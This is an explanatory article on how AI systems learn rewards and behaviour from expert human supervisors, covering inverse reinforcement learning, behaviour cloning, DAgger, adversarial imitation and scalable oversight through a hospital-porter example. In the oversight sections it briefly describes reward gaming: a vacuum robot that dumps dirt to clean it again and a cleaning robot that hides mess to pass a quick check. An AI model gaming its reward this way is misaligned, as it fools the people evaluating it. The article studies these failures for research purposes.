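# Learning rewards and good behaviour from an expert human supervisor

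## What an expert supervisor can tell a learning system

An AI system (the learner) can learn a task from a person who already understands it (the supervisor). The supervisor may demonstrate the task, grade the learner's attempts, write down a goal, or step in when something is about to go wrong. The learner works out from this what to do. A supervisor who performs the task where the learner can watch is called an expert.

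Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and keeps to those that raise a numerical score. Researchers turned to human teachers because some tasks, such as driving, don't come with a score the way Go and chess do. Jordan Alexander points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that a programmer who tried to write one for driving would have to list every behaviour that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Good drivers make such trade-offs without ever having written them down, and researchers hope to recover them some other way.

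### A porter and two corridors

A hospital porter carries samples from the laboratory to a ward. The short corridor takes 2 minutes and passes sleeping patients. The long one takes 3 minutes and passes nobody.

A state is the part of the situation at one moment that matters for what comes next, such as the porter standing at the laboratory door with a sample. An action is something the porter can do there, such as turning into the short corridor. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after the porter acts, including the chance that a trolley blocks the way. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. This porter takes the long way on 9 trips out of 10, so a learner who has watched those trips would estimate the policy at the laboratory door as 0.9 for the long way and 0.1 for the short way.

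The reward function scores what happens. Here it subtracts one point per minute and w points for passing the patients, so the long way scores −3 and the short way scores −2 − w. The learner does not know w, which is the number of minutes of delay worth accepting to spare the sleeping patients one disturbance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a reward of this general form, a weighted sum of features that the learner can observe but whose weights it must find.

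The learner aims to do well over all future trips, so it adds up its rewards into a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If each trip is one step and γ is 0.9, a steady reward of r per trip gives a return of 10r. Always going the long way returns −30, always going the short way returns −20 − 10w, and the porter's own mixture returns −29 − w. If w is 3, those are −30, −50 and −32, and the porter is close to the best possible. If w is 0.5, the short way is best at −25 and the porter, at −29.5, is wasting time. Discounting does not change the ranking here because no trip affects the next one. It would if woken patients rang for staff all night and slowed every later delivery, and a learner with γ near 0 would then ignore most of that delay.

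A Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for this research, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, with the discount factor γ fixed at 1 because they study a single run of finite length.

A porter who always chose the better route would take the long way only if w were at least 1, and the short way only if w were at most 1. Nine trips of one kind and one of the other would then imply that w is exactly 1. That conclusion is far too precise to draw from a single trip that may have been a mistake, so the learner needs some account of why the tenth trip went differently.

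### What the supervisor can supply

Watching the supervisor is only one way to learn about w. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of supervision in a single form. The supervisor picks one option from a set, and a rule called the grounding translates each option into a course of behaviour. The learner assumes that the supervisor is more likely to pick options with higher reward. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this likelihood rises exponentially with reward. The kinds of supervision differ in what the options are and in whether they are laid out explicitly.

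In a demonstration, the expert chooses from everything they could have done, while in a comparison the supervisor chooses the better of two recorded attempts. The porter has only two routes, so the learner gets much the same information either way, but in a larger world the two kinds of feedback differ. Jeon and colleagues use a grid in which a robot crosses a room with a rug to reach a goal. If both recorded paths end at the goal, the learner can infer something about the rug from the supervisor's choice, but nothing about whether the goal is worth reaching. It can learn about both from a demonstration, because the person could have walked somewhere else. The drawback of demonstrations is that the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from. It might assume that the porter chose between two routes when the porter had not heard that the short corridor had reopened.

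Scores would be even more informative if supervisors gave them on the same scale as the reward. If a ward sister gave a short trip −5 on that scale, the learner could immediately work out that w = 3. But people do not keep to such a scale. Jeon and colleagues cite empirical studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the supervisor had expected.

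A supervisor can also write the objective down, but that often doesn't settle what the system should do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a written reward as evidence about the true one, reliable in the situations its designer had in mind. For example, a manager who sets w = 3 while thinking of the night shift has not considered noon, when the patients are awake and the detour is pointless.

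Supervisors can also give less formal advice. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one partner teaching the other through free-form messages. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of games, descriptions of what was good or bad in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise and criticism as their pupils improved. Instructions were probably rare because it is harder to spell out the best path than to name what makes a path good.

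Finally, the supervisor can take over, as when the porter grabs the robot's cart as it turns into the short corridor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes such interventions from corrections made after the event. After a correction, the learner has both the original attempt and the better one, but after an intervention it can only estimate how the original would have ended. Switching a robot off is the bluntest intervention, and Jeon and colleagues interpret it as the person preferring a robot that stands still to whatever it was about to do. People who design human oversight want this power for a simpler reason. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes handover as a person taking control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.

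A learner can combine several kinds of feedback. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave its learner demonstrations at the outset and collected comparisons during training. Jeon and colleagues found support for that order when they let a simulated learner request whichever kind it expected to be most informative. The learner did best with demonstrations early, when it knew little about the reward, and with comparisons later.

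### Two senses of scalable oversight

All of these methods take up somebody's time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the term scalable oversight for the problem that arises when a designer can evaluate the true objective but doesn't have time to do so often. Their example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quick measures such as visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can score well on that measure by hiding the mess. They proposed studying a learner that sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions, while its designers still evaluate it on all of them. Such a learner has to discover which quick measures predict the full evaluation, and when they stop doing so.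 For the porter's robot, the full evaluation might be a nurse's review of how every patient slept, and the quick measure might be the reading from a sound meter in the corridor.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that about an hour of non-experts' time was enough to teach a learning system complex new behaviours. The non-experts compared short clips of the system's behaviour, covering less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

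The first sense assumes that the supervisor's judgement is sound but scarce, and the later sense drops the assumption that it is sound. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task requires. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) formalises this by treating people's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. The porter would face this problem if the learner started to plan deliveries for the whole hospital and the porter could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one.

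In Bowman and colleagues' research design, experts evaluate the work instead of teaching the model. The experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than most people but worse than specialists. Non-specialists then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and specialists mark the result only at the end. In the first trial, answer keys stood in for the specialists, and people working with an AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone. The eventual aim is to do without experts.

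The literature often conflates the two senses. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists costly evaluation and hard evaluation under one heading, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) groups agents that work too fast for review with agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise in a single sentence. The distinction matters because a bigger budget for supervisors' time eases the first problem but may do nothing for the second. For the second, researchers have proposed protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) had identified no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production.

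### Four assumptions in the word "expert"

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Calling the behavior "optimal" makes several separate claims about the person.

One assumption is that the expert knows the dynamics. Suppose the porter believes, wrongly, that the long corridor also takes 2 minutes. The detour then seems to add no time, so any concern for the patients, however slight, justifies it. A learner that assumes the porter knows the true times will still conclude that w is at least 1. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, produced this failure in simulation: a standard method learned the wrong reward from users with mistaken beliefs about how their actions worked, but learned an accurate one once it had an estimate of those beliefs. Real people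 have such mistaken beliefs too. When 12 participants played a spacecraft-landing game, a model of their beliefs about the physics explained their actions better than the real physics did.

The expert must also know the goal. A porter in their first week may not yet know how much the patients' sleep matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. A system that treated the early choices as the viewer's settled taste would learn the wrong preferences.

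Someone can know both things and still act badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Sometimes people simply lack the skill to act well. Alexander notes that hardly anyone could specify the joint movements that make a simulated figure run, even though anyone can see whether it is running properly.

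The fourth assumption, that the expert errs in a way the learner can model, matters a good deal because nobody acts perfectly. The usual model is random noise. Evans and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, and they give an example in which this changes the inference. An agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows for temptation at close range gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, but the inferred preference is for doughnuts if the model leaves out temptation. The porter's one short trip in ten raises the same difficulty. It might be a lapse, or the sample might have been urgent that night, in which case the trip was not an error.

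The five main approaches to using a supervisor depend on these assumptions to different degrees. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind the expert's actions and then maximises that reward. Behaviour cloning copies the actions without inferring a reward. A third approach collects scores or comparisons from the supervisor and trains a reward model to predict them. An assistance game treats the person and the machine as partners with the same reward function, which only the person knows. The fifth approach keeps the expert available so that the learner can hand over dangerous choices.

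| View | Knows the dynamics | Knows the goal | Acts well | Errs in a way the learner can model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Copy the actions | No | No | No | No |
| Ask for judgements | Enough to judge what is on show | Yes | No | Yes, when judging |
| Cooperative game | Yes | Yes | Yes, and teaches well | Yes, if the person errs |
| Expert on call | Yes, or has sound beliefs | Yes | Mostly | Yes, within limits |

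The guarantee in the row for copying is that the imitator will resemble the expert, not that it will behave well. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) assumes only that the expert's policy belongs to some known countable class of policies. It shows that events that would have been unlikely with the expert in charge stay unlikely under the imitator. If the expert is a careless porter who wakes the patients, a faithful imitator will wake them too, so guaranteeing good behaviour requires the other assumptions as well.

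The cooperative game requires the most of the person. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human knows the reward and plays one half of the best possible joint strategy, which can mean acting less efficiently to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the requirement that the human be rational.

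In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the learner knows neither the environment nor the reward, but can call on an adviser who knows both. The adviser may make mistakes, as long as they are sufficiently more likely to take better actions than worse ones. If the adviser has only beliefs about the environment, the learner can do as well as those beliefs allow. A sequel, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), notes that the first result required an adviser whose most likely action was always the best one, and weakens that requirement in a setting where the learner observes the reward directly.

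The five views disagree on four questions. The first is whether behaviour can reveal a reward function at all, since every w above 1 fits a porter who never takes the short way. The second is how inaccurate the inferred reward will be if the learner's model of the expert is wrong. The third is whether a learned reward lets the learner do better than its teacher. The fourth is whether supervisors can judge work that they cannot fully see or could not do themselves.

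## Inferring the expert's goal from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a system first infers the expert's goal and then acts on it. Inferring the goal is an extra step if the aim is only to behave like the expert. Ng and Russell justified this step in 2000 by arguing that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

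The main appeal of inferring the expert's reward is that it can transfer to changed conditions. Suppose building work lengthens the porter's quiet route from 3 minutes to 6. A learner that copied the porter's habits still takes that route on nine trips out of ten, while one that inferred w = 3 compares −6 for the quiet route with −5 for the short one and switches. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics in which the expert demonstrated it, while a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics that nobody has demonstrated.

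A reward can also be far shorter to describe than a policy, which needs an entry for every state. Abbeel and Ng showed the benefit on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, where the reward depended on only 64 weights, one for each block of squares. A learner that inferred the weights came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while one that copied the expert's action in each square, and moved at random in squares the expert had never visited, needed far more. The test favoured the first learner, because the true reward had exactly the form it assumed.

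### What an optimal expert gives away

Ng and Russell started with an expert who never errs and whose whole policy the learner knows. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state under that action, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, and let R list the reward of each state. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

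(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the discounted return from each state if the expert's policy is followed forever. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives how much higher this return is, on average, from the next state under the expert's action than from the next state under action a. The condition therefore requires that departing from the expert's policy for a single step never increases the expected return. It is linear in R, so linear programming can search the rewards that satisfy it.

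Far too many reward functions make the expert's behaviour optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore added further criteria. They looked for the reward with the widest gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, capped the size of the rewards, and added a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. For example, if a porter always goes the long way, the optimality condition gives w ≥ 1, and the gap is w − 1. The programmer's choice of penalty then determines which w in that range the program returns. If the penalty per unit of w is less than 1, it returns the largest w that the cap allows. If the penalty is more than 1, it returns w = 1.

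### Doing as well as the expert without knowing the goal

Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that would do as well as the expert under the true reward weights, whatever those were, instead of trying to recover the weights themselves.

They write their weighted sum of features as w·φ(s), where each feature in φ lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. For any policy π, they define the feature expectations μ(π) as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The return of π is then simply w·μ(π). Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then

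|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the learner does not need to know the true one.

The porter averages 2.9 minutes and 0.1 disturbances per trip, which earns a reward of −2.9 − 0.1w, where w is the penalty per disturbance. A robot with the same two averages earns the same reward whether w is 0.5 or 3, but it is also as wasteful as the porter.

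To find such a policy, the learner starts a collection with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The learner can then match the expert's feature expectations to within ε by drawing one policy from the collection at the start, with suitable probabilities, and sticking to it.

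Abbeel and Ng tried this method on a simulated motorway. One of them drove in five styles for two minutes each, and the learner learned to imitate all five. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The driver spent about 12% of the time in collision and the learner about 13%, and the learned reward gave collisions a positive weight. The method cannot distinguish a good goal from a bad one. The experiment also did not test whether the learned weights were right, because the driver's true rewards were unknown and the researchers picked the final policies by inspection.

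If the true reward depends partly on something missing from the features, the guarantee weakens, and the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the missing part.

### Experts who sometimes slip

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) drops the assumption that the expert is faultless and assumes instead that the expert tends to choose well. In this model, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter β measures the expert's reliability. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and when β is large the expert almost always chooses the best action.

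For the porter, no trip affects the next, so the two routes differ in value by w − 1 and the model reduces to

P(long) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − 1))).

If nine trips in ten are long, P(long) is 0.9, which requires β(w − 1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The same ten trips therefore give w = 3.2 if β = 1 and w = 2.1 if β = 2. The learner infers a smaller w when β is larger because a more reliable porter would make this many mistakes only if the choice were close. As β grows without limit, w falls towards 1, because a porter who never makes mistakes would mix long and short trips only if both were equally good.

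The disagreement is harmless in the present building, because both values favour the long way, but it starts to matter when the learner applies its reward somewhere new. In a hospital where the detour takes 2.5 minutes longer, the learner that assumed β = 1 still takes it, while the learner that assumed β = 2 goes the short way and wakes the patients. The case for IRL depends on reusing learned rewards in new places like this, so the assumed reliability is an important part of the method.

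Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over w instead of a single value. They start from a prior, which is how plausible each reward is before any demonstration, and multiply it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward to obtain a posterior distribution. If every w is equally plausible at first and β = 1, then after ten trips there is a 90% probability that w lies between about 1.9 and 6.2. The learner can average the reward over the posterior and find the best policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

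The prior can also encode outside knowledge. If most states probably carry no reward, for example, the prior can peak at zero. With that prior and a faultless expert, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. In random simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, with competent but suboptimal demonstrators, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than that algorithm did. Ramachandran and Amir still assume that the expert is not exploring and does not change policy along the way, so demonstrations from a porter in their first week would mislead the learner.

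Economists arrived at the same formula but explain the tenth trip differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard form of IRL is the same model as the dynamic discrete choice models of econometrics. In those models, the agent makes no mistakes. Before each decision, every option receives a random bonus that the agent can see but the observer cannot, and the agent takes the option with the highest total value, bonus included. Because the bonuses are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the agent's choice probabilities follow the exponential formula exactly.

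A slip and an urgent sample therefore predict the same pattern of trips, so watching more trips will not show which one explains the short trip. The robot still needs to know, because it should never take a short trip if the expert's was a slip, but should learn to recognise urgent samples if the sample was urgent.

### Whole routes and the taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions. Many different mixtures of behaviour can match an imperfect expert's averages, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no basis for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When the outcome of each action is certain, this makes the probability of each route proportional to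 the exponential of its total reward. The weights that produce the match also make the demonstrated routes most likely.

The two rules can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B. Applying the exponential rule at each junction gives one route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share their first stretch of road. Applying it to whole routes gives each a probability of one third. They regard the first result as a defect, since equally good routes should be equally likely.

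The route-based rule also has an oddity. If a pillar stands in the porter's short corridor, the porter can pass it on the left or the right, which makes two short routes. At β = 1, the learner then needs w = 3.9 under the route-based rule to explain the same nine long trips in ten, while the junction-based rule still gives w = 3.2. Deciding which rule describes people better requires data.

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and represented the road network as over 300,000 road segments. They gave each route a reward based on 22 weighted features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and dropped the roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the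 routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations.

| Method of prediction | Average share of the route's distance predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin IRL | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Exponential rule over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The route-based rule performed best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But its lead over the junction-based rule was small, and it still missed more than a tenth of the route on nearly half the trips. It improved more clearly on the fastest route, which suggests that the drivers cared about more than time, or at least that road type and turns provide information that speed alone does not.

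The experiment is also relevant to transfer, because one set of 22 weights served every destination. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a model that learns turning habits directly would need new habits for each destination and each road closure, with very little data for most of them. However, all the trips were in one city, so the experiment did not test whether the weights would work in another.

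### A classifier that supplies the reward

These methods take a lot of computation because the learner has to solve a planning problem again each time it tries a new reward. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the Bayesian version can require this thousands of times. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should do this if the goal is only to act like the expert.

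If nothing restricts the form of the reward, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The reward rises for whatever the learner does less often than the expert and falls for whatever it does more often, until the two occupancy measures match.

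Ho and Ermon's algorithm trains the learner to match the expert's behaviour directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, and gives the learner more reward for pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The algorithm alternates between training the classifier and training the learner. This design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

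Suppose the porter's apprentice robot begins by taking each corridor half the time. Given equal numbers of trips from the robot and the porter, the best possible classifier assigns a long trip a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, of being the porter's, and a short trip 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The robot therefore gets more reward for going the long way and does so more often. Once it takes the long corridor on nine trips in ten, the classifier gives 50% for both corridors and can do no better than guess.

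At that point the reward no longer distinguishes between the corridors. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says the method cannot be fully classed as IRL because it does not recover the reward function. The method therefore loses the advantage Ng and Russell claimed for rewards. If building work lengthens the quiet route, the robot has no recovered reward function from which to work out a new policy.

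In exchange, the method scales to large problems and needs no hand-picked features. On simulated physical control tasks, it outperformed competing methods by a wide margin. Ho and Ermon show that Abbeel and Ng's approach is the special case in which the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, and that imitation can fail there if no such sum explains the expert's behaviour. However, the learner must try out its policy in the environment or a simulator to produce behaviour for the classifier to evaluate.

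### How many demonstrations are enough

Abbeel and Ng proved that with k features, the learner comes within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ if it sees

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, getting within a tenth of the largest possible return takes about 1,750 demonstrations. Two minutes of driving were enough on the simulated motorway, so the guarantee is very cautious. Its form is also discouraging: halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations.

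Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner's excess error in maximum-entropy IRL falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure the gap between the expert's behaviour and the learner's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Earlier results had the error falling as 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement took a hundred times the data, whereas now it takes ten times. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, provided each error is counted by how much it affects behaviour.

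The porter's case follows this pattern. At β = 1, the typical error in w is about 3.3/√n, or 0.33 after 100 trips and 0.11 after 1,000, so the squared error drops tenfold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that when each action's outcome is certain and the model of the expert is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights. It remains open whether a practical algorithm can reach the statistical limit when outcomes are uncertain.

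The theorem requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that every weight affect behaviour, and that the learner know the dynamics and have enough demonstrations for the rate to apply. If no reward in the assumed family explains the expert, the learner converges on the one that fits best. The analysis also fixes the expert's reliability in advance. If the porter's β is really 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner becomes more certain that w is 3.2 as it sees more trips, when the correct value is 2.1.

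Behaviour cloning achieves the same 1/n rate as IRL when a simple formula describes the expert's policy, so the faster rate doesn't automatically give IRL an advantage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, setting aside the computation required, IRL is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is hard to describe, and cloning is preferable in the opposite case. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches. It first estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations, then derives a reward from that policy, with error bounds for both steps.

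A learner needs fewer demonstrations if it can choose where to watch the expert. The porter's trips reveal little about w because the choice is usually easy. If w is 3.2 and β is 1, the porter would take the detour on half of the trips in a building where it adds 3.2 minutes, and each trip there would provide nearly three times as much information. Villin and colleagues use this idea in a learner that cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then asks for demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. They too assume that the learner knows how reliable the expert is, and a wrong assumption adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed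 model.

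## Copying the expert's actions without inferring a goal

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, without modelling the expert's reasons. The usual training objective is the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/p) over all recorded actions, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the expert took. For the porter's ten trips, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the nine-to-one split, and the learner can find this policy without w or β.

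### What a faithful copy guarantees

The safety argument for imitation is that a good copy does little that the expert would not have done. If the porter never wheels the cart through an operating theatre, an accurate copy won't either, even if nobody thought to forbid it. A learner that maximises an inferred reward instead searches for high-scoring strategies, and may find one that no porter would consider.

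Cohen and colleagues make this argument precise for a learner that starts out ignorant and cannot restart. In most earlier theory, the learner practises in episodes that restart, as a driving program would if it received a new car after every crash. Their learner keeps a list of candidate models of the expert and updates the probability of each one whenever the expert acts. At each step it considers the few most probable models and finds the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. It then takes each action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner lets the expert choose.

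Suppose two models of the porter are still plausible. One gives the long corridor a probability of 0.9 and the short one 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The learner takes the long corridor with probability 0.7, takes the short one with probability 0.1, and asks the porter with probability 0.2. It asks less often as evidence accumulates and the models' predictions converge. Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client left.

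The theorem on rare events is far weaker than that result. If the learner asks with probability q, the chance of any one action is at most 1 + q times what it would be with the porter in charge. In the example, the chance of taking the short corridor rises from 10% to 12%. These factors multiply over a long run, so an unlikely event can become much more likely. Cohen and colleagues' bound on the probability of a bad event shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer under the expert, but only as a power of a logarithm. With two actions, 100 steps, even odds on the true model at the start and a 5% cut-off for dropping improbable models, the bound falls below 1 only for events with a probability below about 10⁻⁹²⁰ under the expert. The theorem proves that the safety argument holds in principle, but its bound is too loose to use in practice. It also requires the expert's true policy to be among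 the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic.

### How small errors grow

A robot that copies the expert but cannot ask for help may be unable to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it predicts the porter's action wrongly on a fraction ε = 0.001 of the steps along the porter's routes, and a delivery takes T = 100 steps. Nearly one delivery in ten then contains a mistake. A wrong turn may lead into a basement that the porter never entered during the demonstrations. The robot has learned nothing useful about the basement, so it may keep making mistakes until the delivery ends. If every mistake spoils all the remaining steps, the robot loses about 5 steps per delivery on average. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the average loss is at most εT² in general, or 10 steps here. A robot that got back on course straight after each mistake would lose only about εT, or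 0.1 steps.

Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger algorithm in 2011 to get closer to the smaller figure. The robot makes deliveries itself, and the porter records what they would have done in each state the robot reached. The robot adds those answers to its training data, retrains and makes more deliveries, so it learns how to get out of the basement as well as how to avoid it.

DAgger helps more when mistakes are easier to recover from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) expresses this with a recoverability parameter μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert's policy takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's bound grows with μT, whereas the classical bound for cloning grows with T². The advantage is large if a wrong turn delays the robot by a minute, but it disappears if the robot can fall down the stairs, because μ can then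 be as large as the value of the whole delivery. DAgger also needs the porter's time throughout training, and the robot has to get lost before the porter can correct it.

For years, researchers took the εT² bound to mean that cloning needs far more demonstrations as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues show that this need not be so when the learner trains with the logarithmic loss. They count whole trips instead of single steps. Until the robot first departs from what the porter would do, both follow the same path. The chance that a trip contains a departure is therefore the same along the porter's trips as along the robot's, and the loss is at most that chance multiplied by R, the largest possible total reward. With N candidate policies and n demonstrations, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

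8R · ln(2N/δ) / n.

The length of the trip affects the bound only through R. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 850 demonstrations keep the loss to a tenth of R, whether the trip has 100 steps or 1,000. Under the older reasoning, with ε still at 0.001, the loss on a 1,000-step trip could be total.

The result requires that the expert always take the same action in the same state, that the expert's policy be among the candidates, and that the same parameters govern every step, as they do in a neural network that the robot uses throughout. A porter who mixes routes breaks the first condition. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations can again grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner may question the expert. If each step has its own policy, DAgger keeps its advantage. The εT² inequality still holds, because a given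 error rate per step can cause that much loss. Foster and colleagues correct the estimate of how many demonstrations it takes to reduce the errors. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task. They caution that cloning may do worse in practice when, for example, no candidate policy matches the expert.

### An expert who never needs to look

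Better training does not help when the expert knows something that the learner has to find out. Suppose a ward has two doors and staff lock one of them each day. The porter hears by telephone which one is open and walks straight to it. The robot gets no call, but it could find out by reading a notice round the corner, which takes half a minute. In the demonstrations the porter uses each door half the time and never goes near the notice, so a robot that copies the porter picks a door at random. If choosing the wrong door adds four minutes to a trip, guessing adds two minutes on average, while reading the notice adds only half a minute.

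More demonstrations don't help, because the porter never walks to the notice in any of them. DAgger doesn't help either, because a porter who is asked what they would do in the robot's place will name a door. The robot could copy the porter successfully if the notice hung in plain view, because it could then learn that the notice predicts the porter's choice. The problem arises when the expert already has information that the learner must act to obtain.

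*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting difference between expert and learner the imitation gap. It proves that the best possible copy takes each action with the expert's average probability across all the situations that look alike to the learner. This averaging also undermines the safety argument, because the copy tries a locked door on half its trips, while the porter never does. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the expert's choices depend only on history the learner can also see.

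Weihs and colleagues built a task called Poisoned Doors to show how badly an imitator can perform. One door has a combination lock and hides a reward of 1. One of the other doors hides a reward of 2 and the rest hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change in every episode. The expert, unlike the student, knows where the 2 is and opens that door. With four doors, a student that copies the expert perfectly picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and averages −0.67, although it could get 1 every time if it worked out the combination. In the experiments, pure imitation averaged −0.59, reinforcement learning alone got 0, and methods that combined the two got −0.17. Starting with imitation made matters worse because the student first had to unlearn opening the unlocked doors and then find the combination by chance.

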